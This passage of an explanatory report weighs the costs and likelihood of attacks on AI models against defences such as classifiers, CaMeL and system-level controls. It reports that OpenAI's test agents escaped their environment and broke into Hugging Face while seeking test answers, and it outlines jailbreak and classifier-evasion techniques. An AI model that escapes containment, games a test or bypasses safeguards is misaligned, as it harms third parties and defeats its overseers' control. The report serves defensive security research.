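Here A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the company gives up. Suppose the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. In 10,000 inputs, it makes 495 ordinary mistakes and fails on all 100 attacks, a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 per cent accuracy also makes 595 errors. Below that accuracy, the company is better off with the normal model, even before counting the cost of the extra training.

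Both assumptions about success favour the robust model, yet Raff and colleagues still advise most companies against building one. But their advice depends heavily on the other numbers. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same equation the robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

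They did not measure how often attacks occur either. They rate attacks as realistic, solvable, unrealistic or impractical, using their own judgement to estimate each one's frequency and cost. They call attacks with full access to the model impractical because anyone with that much access probably has an easier option. For instance, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record.

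To support these judgements, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight attacks that other sources had presented as real or practical.

| Case | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Text from the product's list of trusted files made malware look harmless | Outsiders reported the flaw |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by collecting its translations | Academic demonstration |
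| Facial recognition service | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Outsiders reported the flaw |
| Patterned sticker on a hat | The sticker hid the wearer from face recognition | Academic demonstration |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | A transfer attack used a copy built from data in the filter's emails | Outsiders reported the flaw |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes | Theft of $77 million |
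| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | Microsoft denied it |
| Voice recognition | A sound played during speech made the system accept an impostor | Academic demonstration |

Only the tax fraud was clearly a successful crime, and the account of it gives no sign that the thieves computed gradients through the tax office's model. Raff and colleagues deliberately left out cases that relied on human effort alone, which should have favoured technically advanced attacks, but they still found little sign of criminals using them.

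Several of the demonstrated attacks would also not have been worth carrying out in practice. The translation attack copied only one language pair. Copying a service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so a rival would do better to build its own system. The sticker on the hat might fool a camera, but anyone watching would notice it.

The Cylance case is an exception. The company sold its detector to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and study it for as long as they liked. Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable remedies in that case. They also recommend it for some governments, banks and companies that supply models to other companies, which face determined attackers or offer attackers a large reward.

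Raff and colleagues treat the share of attacks as fixed in their equation, but attackers respond to what defenders do. If companies fix their ordinary security flaws and leave their models as they are, attacking the model may become the easiest option. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen eventually, so their advice against robust training may not hold for long.

### Do attackers know their own odds?

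Attackers can make the calculation only if they know what each method costs and how often it works. Researchers have struggled to find these numbers. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study why attackers adopt new methods, because the factors behind their decisions remained "unclear and, importantly, unquantified".

An attacker is especially unsure of his odds in a transfer attack on a commercial chatbot, because he has to pay for the string before he can find out whether it works there. If the string in the worked example succeeded 35 per cent of the time instead of 90, the threshold would rise from $8,250 to $99,000. At 30 per cent or less, the string would never be the better choice. He can test a handwritten prompt for $50, so an attacker who doesn't know his odds has another reason to start with the cheap method.

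An attacker might also choose the cheaper attack without calculating anything. People who copy a jailbreak from a forum may be using the first one they found. Habit and imitation would produce much the same record of attacks as comparing costs would, so the popularity of cheap attacks doesn't show that attackers weigh costs carefully.

The worked example depends even more on the assumption that attempts are independent. Repeating a prompt can help against a language model, but a filter that recognises the trick will probably block all five emails. In the extreme case where the five attempts always succeed or fail together, the fraudster's chance stays at 30 per cent and the threshold is about $7,900 instead of $69,800. A real product would fall somewhere in between. Failed attempts may also alert the company or get the attacker's account closed, which makes repetition less attractive.

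The value of a successful attack is also hard to measure. A prankster may want attention, and a government may want information that has no market price. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even state-backed attackers have limited resources, so cost still matters to them. But if an observer can assign any value to success, almost any choice can be made to look rational after the fact. The economic explanation is easier to test when it predicts a change, such as attackers moving to a more expensive method once the cheap one stops working.

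## When does computing an attack become worth its cost?

Since 2024, some AI developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak, so attackers have less reason to keep using low-cost methods. The best measurements come from authorised testers, so they show how the cost of an attack has changed but not how criminals have responded.

### How long it takes to beat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on many forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert got the first model to answer questions about biological misuse in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with the second model took more than seven hours and required inventing a new jailbreak.

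In the earlier example of the fraudster, a roughly fortyfold increase would raise the price of a handwritten prompt from $50 to $2,000, making the computed string a better buy for any target worth attacking. However, a safeguard that makes prompts harder to write by hand may also make the string more expensive or less likely to work.

Safeguards have improved unevenly. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI often found jailbreaks for other subjects much faster. Basic, widely shared prompts still worked on some recent models, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

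AISI partly credits the improvement to extra monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers. These are separate models that read the user's messages and the main model's answers, and stop anything that looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large trial. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

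They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The only apparent success depended on a conventional programming bug that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which would have made it hard to sell.

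In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions with eight questions. One important change was to have the classifier read each answer with the conversation that led to it.

| System | Attack queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the trial | Time to find one | Computing cost compared with the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and answers | 695,000 | 4 | 27 hours on average | 100% |
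| Answers checked in context | 226,000 | 1 | 100 hours | 150% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 569,000 | None | | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | None | | 3.5% |

The times come from only five jailbreaks, and the testers reported their own hours. The systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between trials. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and it costs Anthropic far less to run than the oldest version did. Anthropic can therefore make attacks take more work without spending more itself.

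Cunningham et al. and AISI report that experts with automated tools have defeated safeguards of this kind outside the bounty programmes, though the experts may not have used gradients. Classifiers remove much of the advantage of the gradient-based attack GCG. Even if GCG's string gets the model to comply, the harmful answer appears in plain words, which a classifier can detect and block. Sharma et al. include GCG among the attacks that their output classifier helps prevent.

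Testers got past the older classifiers by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. A person can write such prompts, but an attacker who uses them may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another.

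### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker who finds one model too difficult to attack can try another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker could save by switching. They tested four models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and invented earlier messages, mostly from public papers, code and forums, and used a program to combine them into complete attacks.

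The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects covering weapons and computer attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
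| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, explains that the prices apply to an attacker who uses its toolkit. These prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, so they aren't market prices. The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend, if such a jailbreak exists.

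Someone who wants help with a weapon or a computer attack has little reason to spend $14,000 on one model when another costs $58, so better safeguards on some models mostly change which model he uses. But a fraudster who wants invoices from one company's email assistant can't choose the model behind it. Strong safeguards are more likely to push attackers towards computed attacks when the target is fixed like this.

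The test can't show whether computed attacks would have done better on the two strongest models, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that keeps adjusting an attack in response to the target, including GCG. They plan to add such methods later.

### Access to weights and fine-tuning

Attackers can use an open-weight model's gradients to compute a jailbreak, but those who want harmful answers can often remove the model's trained refusals more easily. AISI reports that basic techniques do this cheaply. Once the model no longer refuses, the attacker doesn't need to compute a jailbreak. The attacker can also switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

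Some developers filter a model's training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In October 2026, AISI found that this was effective in open-weight models of proteins but might not withstand fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

Open weights are more useful for gradient-based attacks when a company builds its product on an open model. An attacker who knows which model it is can compute a string on the same weights, as researchers did against Gmail's file classifier. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the attacker has only the original weights, and a string computed on them may not work against the product.

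Open models are also catching up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This narrowing doesn't show that strings will transfer better, because equally capable models can still have different weaknesses. It helps gradient-free attacks more directly, because more capable models write better injections and attackers can remove an open model's refusals.

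Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer doesn't see the gradients or the weights, but may be able to weaken the model's refusals by choosing the examples. If the service also reports the loss, the customer learns how close the model is to producing a chosen output and could use the loss to compare candidate strings, partly replacing the gradient. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate, but it doesn't measure the effect.

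### When one success works many times

An attacker can spread the cost of developing a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI calls a "reusable key", over many requests. A flaw in a malware detector can be even more valuable because every customer may run the same model. Attacking widely used AI agents could be similarly valuable, and AISI reports that people increasingly trust agents with tasks such as transferring assets.

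Developers can shorten how long an attack stays useful. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks before testing them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. A trick can keep working after a particular prompt that uses it stops working. A program that produces fresh versions of a trick may therefore be worth more to an attacker than a single computed string, however well the string works at first.

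Developers have a strong reason to pay for an expensive search, because one fix protects all their users. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI also has the model's weights, so it could use gradients where they help. A criminal who starts afterwards has to find an attack that this search missed or that OpenAI failed to fix.

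### Cheaper labour for attackers

The trials measured the effort of an attack mainly in hours of expert work, and AI agents could make that work much cheaper. Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, argues in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that this is already changing the economics of computer crime. His argument covers attacks on organisations in general, not only those on AI systems.

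He expects agents to make sophisticated attacks affordable for less skilled criminals by making it easier to obtain previously unknown software flaws and custom tools. Attacks through software suppliers would also become cheaper. He cites the back door in xz-utils, a widely used set of compression tools, which took immense human effort and patience. Attackers may also worry less about defenders discovering their tools if they can replace them cheaply.

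But Fabian expects agents to speed up simple attacks too. Most organisations have weak passwords, credentials left on disks and accounts with more privileges than they need. Agents are very good at finding these mistakes and using them to move through a network, and they may finish before a human analyst has read the first alert.

According to Fabian, criminals who attack many organisations at once, such as ransomware groups, have the most to gain from AI agents. They can accept some clumsy mistakes in return for speed and lower labour costs. He thinks attackers with specific targets will hesitate to use agents, because an unpredictable one could expose expensive tools or lose access that was hard to get. GTG-1002, the state-backed group that had Claude do most of its work in 2025, is an exception.

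Fabian predicts that within 6 to 12 months, open-weight models will match the cyber abilities of the leading models of August 2026. AISI's measurements make this plausible. His evidence about attackers is weaker. He cites a rise in reports to bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, but this shows only that more people can find flaws. He acknowledges having little concrete information about what real attackers are building.

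Fabian doesn't discuss gradient attacks, but cheaper labour would affect them too. If agents cut both prices in the fraudster's example by 90 per cent, the value at which one computed string becomes a better choice than one handwritten prompt would fall from $8,250 to $825. An agent could also write and send many more prompts for the same money, which would favour handwritten-style attacks unless the product blocked repeated attempts.

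### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents used passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the public internet. They also exploited previously unknown software flaws to leave OpenAI's test environment and to get into Hugging Face's systems, then reused stolen credentials and privileges to go further. None of these methods involved fooling a model with a computed input.

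The intrusion supports both parts of Fabian's argument because the agents exploited both careless mistakes and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but do make attackers considerably more capable. It still recommends basic measures such as limited privileges, isolation and strong authentication.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. OpenAI requested that analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July.

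The case is also weak evidence of what criminals will choose, because the agents stood to make no money and OpenAI paid for their computing time. Some agents could work on a problem for much longer than OpenAI's commercial products allow.

### More sophisticated attacks, or more simple ones?

Some evidence suggests that attacks will become more sophisticated as defences improve. AISI's expert had to invent a jailbreak when a known one no longer worked, and Anthropic's testers needed more time as its classifiers improved. Other evidence suggests that automation will make simple attacks more common. FAR.AI's program broke two leading models by recombining mostly public tricks, and agents can check thousands of accounts for weak passwords, which is tedious for people.

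Both forecasts could be right about different targets. A bank with strong defences might face fewer but more elaborate attacks, while small companies face a larger number of simple ones. The second forecast is better supported on the number of attacks, because mass attackers gain the most from cheap labour and many targets remain easy to attack. The first is better supported for the few products that are both well defended and valuable.

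Neither forecast depends on gradients, because an attack can be sophisticated without them. It might combine several software flaws, or use a program to refine a prompt hundreds of times. Investigators would need to follow the same kinds of target over time to tell the forecasts apart.

| Evidence to collect | If attacks become more sophisticated | If automation multiplies simple attacks |
|---|---|---|
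| What attackers do after a product blocks their usual method | They try a harder method on the same product | They try the same method elsewhere |
| How intruders first get in | More often through previously unknown flaws | Still mostly through known flaws and stolen or weak passwords |
| What criminals sell to one another | Tools built to defeat a particular defence | Tools that run familiar attacks on many targets |
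| Number of attempts per successful breach | Steady or falling | Rising |

Showing a rise in gradient-based attacks would take more specific evidence, such as computed strings in saved inputs or a seized computer containing a tool that produces them. Researchers could also run a controlled test, giving the same agent a fixed budget with and without the target's weights and strengthening the product's defences in stages. If the agent with the weights began to succeed using less of its budget at some stage, that would show how strong a defence has to be before gradients are worth using.

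## Where should defensive research effort go?

Testing when gradient-based attacks become worthwhile would compete with other security research for money and staff. Published papers give some idea of how researchers have divided their effort so far, although companies do much of their security work in private.

### What researchers have studied

Of the 88 conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 72 per cent were about attacks and the rest about defences. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was the only kind of machine learning in 89 per cent of the papers. Researchers tested their ideas on images in 63 per cent of the papers, but only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious reason to evade a model. One paper in five included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

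Apruzzese and colleagues are concerned that research papers together leave gaps, though they don't fault any single paper for studying images or neural networks. One example of a gap is that many companies keep their data in tables and may use simpler models to analyse it, so a defence designed for image networks may not help them.

That review ended before ChatGPT appeared. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer count for language models. The researchers, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used Gemini to extract the attacks mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026. They counted only attacks on deployed models, not attacks on training. Jailbreaks appeared in 712 papers and prompt injections in 192.

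The gradient-based attack GCG appeared in 376 papers, about 40 per cent of the collection and more than any other attack. A paper may mention GCG only for comparison, so this share doesn't measure how much effort went into gradient-based attacks. GCG also appeared under 29 different names, which makes it harder to find what others have already tried.

Research has begun to move towards agents. In the second half of 2023, 92 per cent of the distinct attacks aimed to get a forbidden answer from the model. By the first half of 2026, this share had fallen to 74 per cent, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools had grown from 5 to 16 per cent. Other risks still get little attention. For example, an attacker can raise a company's costs by making its model produce very long answers. One published attack increased the amount of text 46-fold, but none of the six public test sets that Iyer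 and colleagues examined covers this problem.

These counts are approximate. People who checked the extraction found that Gemini had missed about one attack in ten. The papers came from a database that doesn't publish its selection rules and contained only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey. Because the database concentrates on attacks and vulnerabilities, the counts are also a poor guide to how much work went into defences.

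Research on red teams has a different gap, which is that it studies AI attacks and conventional attacks separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional ones. None of the papers on AI red teams described scanning a system or exploiting a conventional bug, and none of the papers on traditional teams described attacking an AI component. Microsoft's red team did both, so the published literature doesn't fully represent what company teams do. But researchers who learn about AI security from that literature will rarely see the combinations of prompts and bugs that caused the most trouble in real products.

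### What practitioners worry about

Apruzzese and colleagues also collected earlier surveys of people who build AI systems. In 2020, researchers asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most didn't know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. A 2021 study of mobile apps found that 41 per cent of those using machine learning had no protection for their models.

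Practitioners may neglect these attacks because they have judged them unlikely, or because they don't understand them. Interviews in 2022 suggested that they don't understand them, so their low concern is weak evidence that the danger is small. Expert warnings have also been unreliable. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022, but nothing in the public record of breaches comes close to that share.

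It is more useful to ask practitioners about facts they know, such as who can reach their data and models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about such facts and compared their answers with what researchers usually assume about six kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion and model theft.

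All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than is realistic. Many poisoning attacks require control of a larger share of the training data than an outsider could reach, and many attacks on closed models require too many queries. Outsiders could generally either send inputs to a model and see its outputs, or do neither. Many companies would therefore never face an attack that requires thousands of free queries, although other attacks need far fewer.

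The survey is a limited guide to current products. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and didn't invite those who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. We can therefore learn little from the results about the many companies that build products on another developer's language model.

Research on language models has a related weakness. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024, some about attacks on language models and others about using the models for security work. More than a fifth drew conclusions about models unlike the ones tested. For example, a defence that works on a small open model may not work on a much larger commercial one. The review checked for nine problems, including this one, and found at least one in every paper. Only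 15.7 per cent of the problems it found were acknowledged in the papers.

### Fixes that don't depend on how the attacker wrote the prompt

A system-level defence is a control outside the model that limits the harm when an attack on the model succeeds. NVIDIA recommends such controls for each of the leading weaknesses its red team found.

| Weakness | Main fix | Further or fallback measure |
|---|---|---|
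| The product runs code that the model wrote | Use the model's answer only to choose from a fixed list of safe functions | Run the code in an isolated environment |
| Users can read documents they shouldn't see | Check how the product passes on each user's permissions from the original source | Design the product around any permissions it can't reproduce |
| Outsiders can add documents to the search | Exclude outside emails or search them separately | Let users choose which sources to search, and check that the results are relevant |
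| Links and images send out private data | Load images only from approved sites, and show the full address of a link before opening it | Remove links and formatting from the answer, or switch them off altogether |

When an analyst asks an assistant for average sales by region, the product could let the model choose from a few functions, such as one that calculates an average and another that sorts a table, instead of running whatever code the model writes. An attacker might still get the model to choose the wrong function and give the analyst a false answer, but couldn't make it run a command on the company's server, because no function on the list does that. The drawback is that the analyst can't get a calculation that the developer didn't foresee.

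Restricting images gives similar protection. If the browser refuses to load anything from the attacker's server, private text can't leave through an image address, whether a person wrote the injected instruction in two minutes or a program computed it over several hours. Defenders then don't have to predict which method attackers will prefer, which is a strong argument for system-level defence because nobody knows how soon computed attacks will become common.

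The relevance check in the table doesn't have this advantage. A filter that judges whether a document is relevant may be a model, and an attacker can write or compute text to fool it. NVIDIA also acknowledges that restricting who can add documents is hard when the product's purpose is to read them. An assistant that ignored every email from outside the company would be safer, but many people want an assistant to handle those emails.

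Studies of older AI systems also support looking beyond the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui et al., 2020) describes what researchers learned from full access to Microsoft AI systems with millions of users. Flaws often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. In one case, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the next model processed it. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed the connection between them.

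Even with complete knowledge of the software and the models, the attackers in this work rarely succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a product should stop answering a user who sends several suspicious inputs. A lockout takes little effort to build but can greatly increase the attacker's work. Like a rate limit, it does not stop a transfer attack that works on the first try.

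Sinha and colleagues compare the weaknesses of AI models to Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors that engineers can't fully repair. The industry blocks the specific attacks it knows about and adds other protections to make new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues want the same approach for AI models, with products designed on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model.

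### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

An agent needs broader protection than a list of safe calculations, because it has to combine tools in ways that its developer can't fully plan. In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design for this problem called CaMeL, which separates the part of an agent that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text.

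Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an invoice from her accountant and send it to her colleague Dana. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One language model sees only the user's request, not her emails. It writes a short program to find the invoice, look up Dana's address and send the message.
2. Another language model reads the emails and extracts the information the program needs. This model can't use any tools.
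3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before the message goes out, the software checks it against the developer's rules, such as a rule about who may receive a confidential file.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a new step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. It might still supply false information, such as a wrong address for Dana. The software can use the record of where the address came from to apply a stricter rule to it or ask the user.

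The CaMeL paper reports that an agent with the defence completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo test environment, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it. The defence therefore made the agent less useful by seven percentage points, but it keeps the agent's actions within the rules even if an attacker completely fools the model that reads the emails. Detectors can't guarantee that they will catch an attack, and adaptive attacks have broken many of them.

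That guarantee depends on rules that someone has to write, and a rule that allows too much will let the attacker through. The design also can't stop a hidden instruction from making a summary false, since producing the summary requires no forbidden action. It fits poorly with requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the user has told the agent to take instructions from untrusted text.

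Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a simpler guideline. Meta advises developers to give an unsupervised agent no more than two of these three abilities in a session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches private correspondence and sends replies has all three. The developer could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. An injected instruction might still produce a bad draft, but the assistant couldn't send private data unless the user approved the message.

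The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it is advice rather than a finished defence with a success rate. An agent that follows it can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could read a malicious web page and then post spam. Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Microsoft's testers got past the approval step partly by wearing people down, so research on how people make these decisions may be as valuable as research on the models.

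Developers don't always include even basic limits. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys 100 papers on agents that researchers built to do security work, such as finding software flaws. It reports that 95 per cent of the agents could operate without human help, but only 13 per cent had a separate layer of safeguards and only 13 per cent had any point for human review. These are research systems, not commercial products, but their builders knew more about security than most developers.

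Restricting a model's permissions also does little when the harm is the model's answer itself. An attacker who wants weapon instructions from a chatbot needs no tools or private data, so the developer has to rely on training or on separate classifiers that block dangerous answers. Similarly, removing a phishing detector's access to email doesn't make its wrong classifications harmless, though a company can add other layers around the detector, as Facebook does around its image model.

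### Why study attacks that few criminals use?

Worst-case research assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works and has time to defeat it. Such an attacker might use gradients, but could also be a patient human expert or someone running a program that keeps rewriting prompts. The case for worst-case research therefore doesn't rest only on the threat from gradient-based attacks.

The most practical benefit of research on attacks tailored to a defence is that it exposes weak defences. Researchers often report how a defence performs against a fixed set of attacks, and a developer may design the defence around that set, even unintentionally. Evtimov and colleagues point to a series of defences that scored well on such tests and then failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The same thing happened to the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. A company that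 had bought one of them because of its original results would have been less protected than those results suggested.

Attackers may learn more about an application than the company expects. Microsoft's testers, for example, learned the names of agents' tools from the agents' responses. It is therefore often realistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the application, though usually not a commercial model's weights. For the same reason, security engineers prefer systems that stay safe even if an attacker knows everything except a secret key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

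Gradient-based attacks are useful for testing models when the defender has the weights, because a program can repeat the same attack on many versions of a model. But testing with them alone can mislead. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares gradient-based attacks, repeated rewriting and ready-made prompt templates on ten language models, and measures how much computation each attack needs. Larger models resisted the gradient-based attack better but gained little protection against the templates. A developer who tested only with gradients might conclude that a larger model was safer, even though an ordinary attacker using templates could break it about as easily as a smaller one.

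Worst-case research can also reveal an attack to defenders before criminals discover it. Defences take years to develop and spread, so research that starts only after the first major breach will come too late for many victims.

Google's work on Gmail's file classifier shows how defensive research can be useful in practice. It produced a defence that took so few resources to run that Google could add it without having to estimate exactly how likely an attack was.

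### When protection costs more than the attack

Most defenses against gradient-based attacks are not cheap. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on the model during training and teach it to handle them correctly. Raff and colleagues showed that the accuracy a model loses through robust training can cost a company more than the attacks would.

A recent paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tests whether a simpler model could avoid the expense. The researchers ran about 2,200 experiments on a public collection of network traffic, using small neural networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 measurements of each connection as input. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and two iterative methods.

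Networks with fewer layers generally resisted the attacks better. Using fewer measurements also helped, up to a point, because the attacker had fewer numbers to change. The researchers' preferred design had one hidden layer and 30 measurements. The strongest attack could move each measurement by about half its normal spread, and fewer than 30 per cent of the altered inputs fooled this network. The same attack fooled the comparison networks more than half the time, even though they had four or five layers, used all 123 measurements and had gone through adversarial training.

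The small network also took about 8 seconds to train. The larger ones took 26 to 37 seconds even without adversarial training, and detected ordinary malicious traffic only slightly better. If these results hold for real network traffic, a company could improve its protection and save money by choosing a simpler model.

However, the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is a waste. The researchers removed the training and changed the number of layers and measurements at the same time. They didn't report how adversarial training would affect the small network, which it might have made safer still. They also assert that most defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit in this field, but they don't measure the losses that such defences would prevent.

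The small network may also be weaker than it looks. It uses a common component called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Its derivative is then zero too, so an attack that relies on the derivative has no indication of which way to change the input. The researchers credit this effect, known as gradient masking, with much of ReLU's advantage. But an attacker might still find a weakness through random changes or a transfer attack. The three attacks in the paper all rely on the target's own gradients, so their results don't show whether these other methods would succeed.
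Using this inexpensive defence with confidence would first require the worst-case testing that the paper's argument seems to make unnecessary.

The better argument against spending heavily in this field is that outsiders can rarely carry out these attacks. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that an attacker has no practical way to query the detector and has to change real network traffic, not just the numbers the model receives. For example, making one packet larger may change several of those numbers at once, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack.

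Companies also retrain many detectors regularly because normal traffic changes. Experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy indicate that retraining can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even if the new data contains no attacks of that kind. A company that already retrains its detector gets this protection without extra work.

### Four proposals for better research

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a researcher may reasonably study an attacker with perfect knowledge, while a company has to prioritise more common threats. They don't ask researchers to give up gradient-based attacks, but they make four proposals to bring research and industry practice closer together.

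They want papers to describe the attacker's relationship to the whole system, including what he knows about each component, what he can read or change, and what he wants to achieve. Such a description would have shown the importance of an attack that exploits how a system shrinks images. The attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different one when the system shrinks it. The model correctly identifies the picture it receives, but the attacker has still fooled the system, so a description of the model alone would miss the weakness.

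Clearer descriptions would also make papers easier to compare. Apruzzese and colleagues found that one paper used "gray-box" for almost the same level of access that another called "white-box." They suggest that papers instead state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of a named component.

Their most relevant proposal for how defenders should spend money is that researchers estimate what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain, which indicates how likely the attack is. Combining that likelihood with the damage gives the risk, and a defence is worth adding if its cost is reasonable compared with that risk. The attacker's gain and the victim's loss need separate estimates. For instance, a prankster who deletes a company's database gains almost nothing, but the company may lose a great deal.

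A product team could apply this to its email assistant as follows, with invented numbers. The team expects ten handwritten attempts a year to steal data through images. Each has a 30 per cent chance of success, and each success would cost $20,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $60,000 a year, so spending $5,000 to restrict images is worthwhile. The team expects one computed attack every 20 years, with a 90 per cent chance of success and the same cost if it succeeds. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $900 a year, which wouldn't justify a $100,000 programme to make the model robust. The image restriction would also block the computed attack if it used the same route.

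Estimates of the resources an attack requires should include human time, which the 88 papers often left out. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how long the attack's code took to write, perhaps from its dated version history. They admit this is imperfect. It measures the inventor's work, while someone who later downloads the finished program may need only a few minutes. A useful estimate would include both times.

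Even recent work that measures the resources an attack requires can leave out the human effort of preparing it. *Risk Under Pressure* measures computation, which makes it possible to compare attacks that differ greatly in how long they run. But a prompt template that uses almost no computation may have taken an expert days to write.

Apruzzese and colleagues also ask companies and universities to collaborate more. Researchers once found that changing certain characters made Google Translate mistranslate text, but from outside they couldn't tell whether the model or the software that prepared its input was responsible. Companies are unlikely to publish their full systems, but they could pay outsiders for reporting flaws, answer researchers' questions, or release simplified diagrams like the description of Facebook's four layers.

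Finally, Apruzzese and colleagues call for a "just culture", in which researchers share their code without fear of blame for honest mistakes. About half of the 88 papers came with code. When the developers of DeepSec, a tool for testing attacks and defences, published theirs, other researchers found flaws in its evaluation. But the criminals who broke into Langflow servers used demonstration code that security researchers had published. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some researchers have good reasons not to release everything. Withholding an attack's code until the developer has fixed the flaw would avoid some of the harm.

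### Who should pay for what?

A product team, a model developer and a public research funder can act on different problems, so they should divide their money differently.

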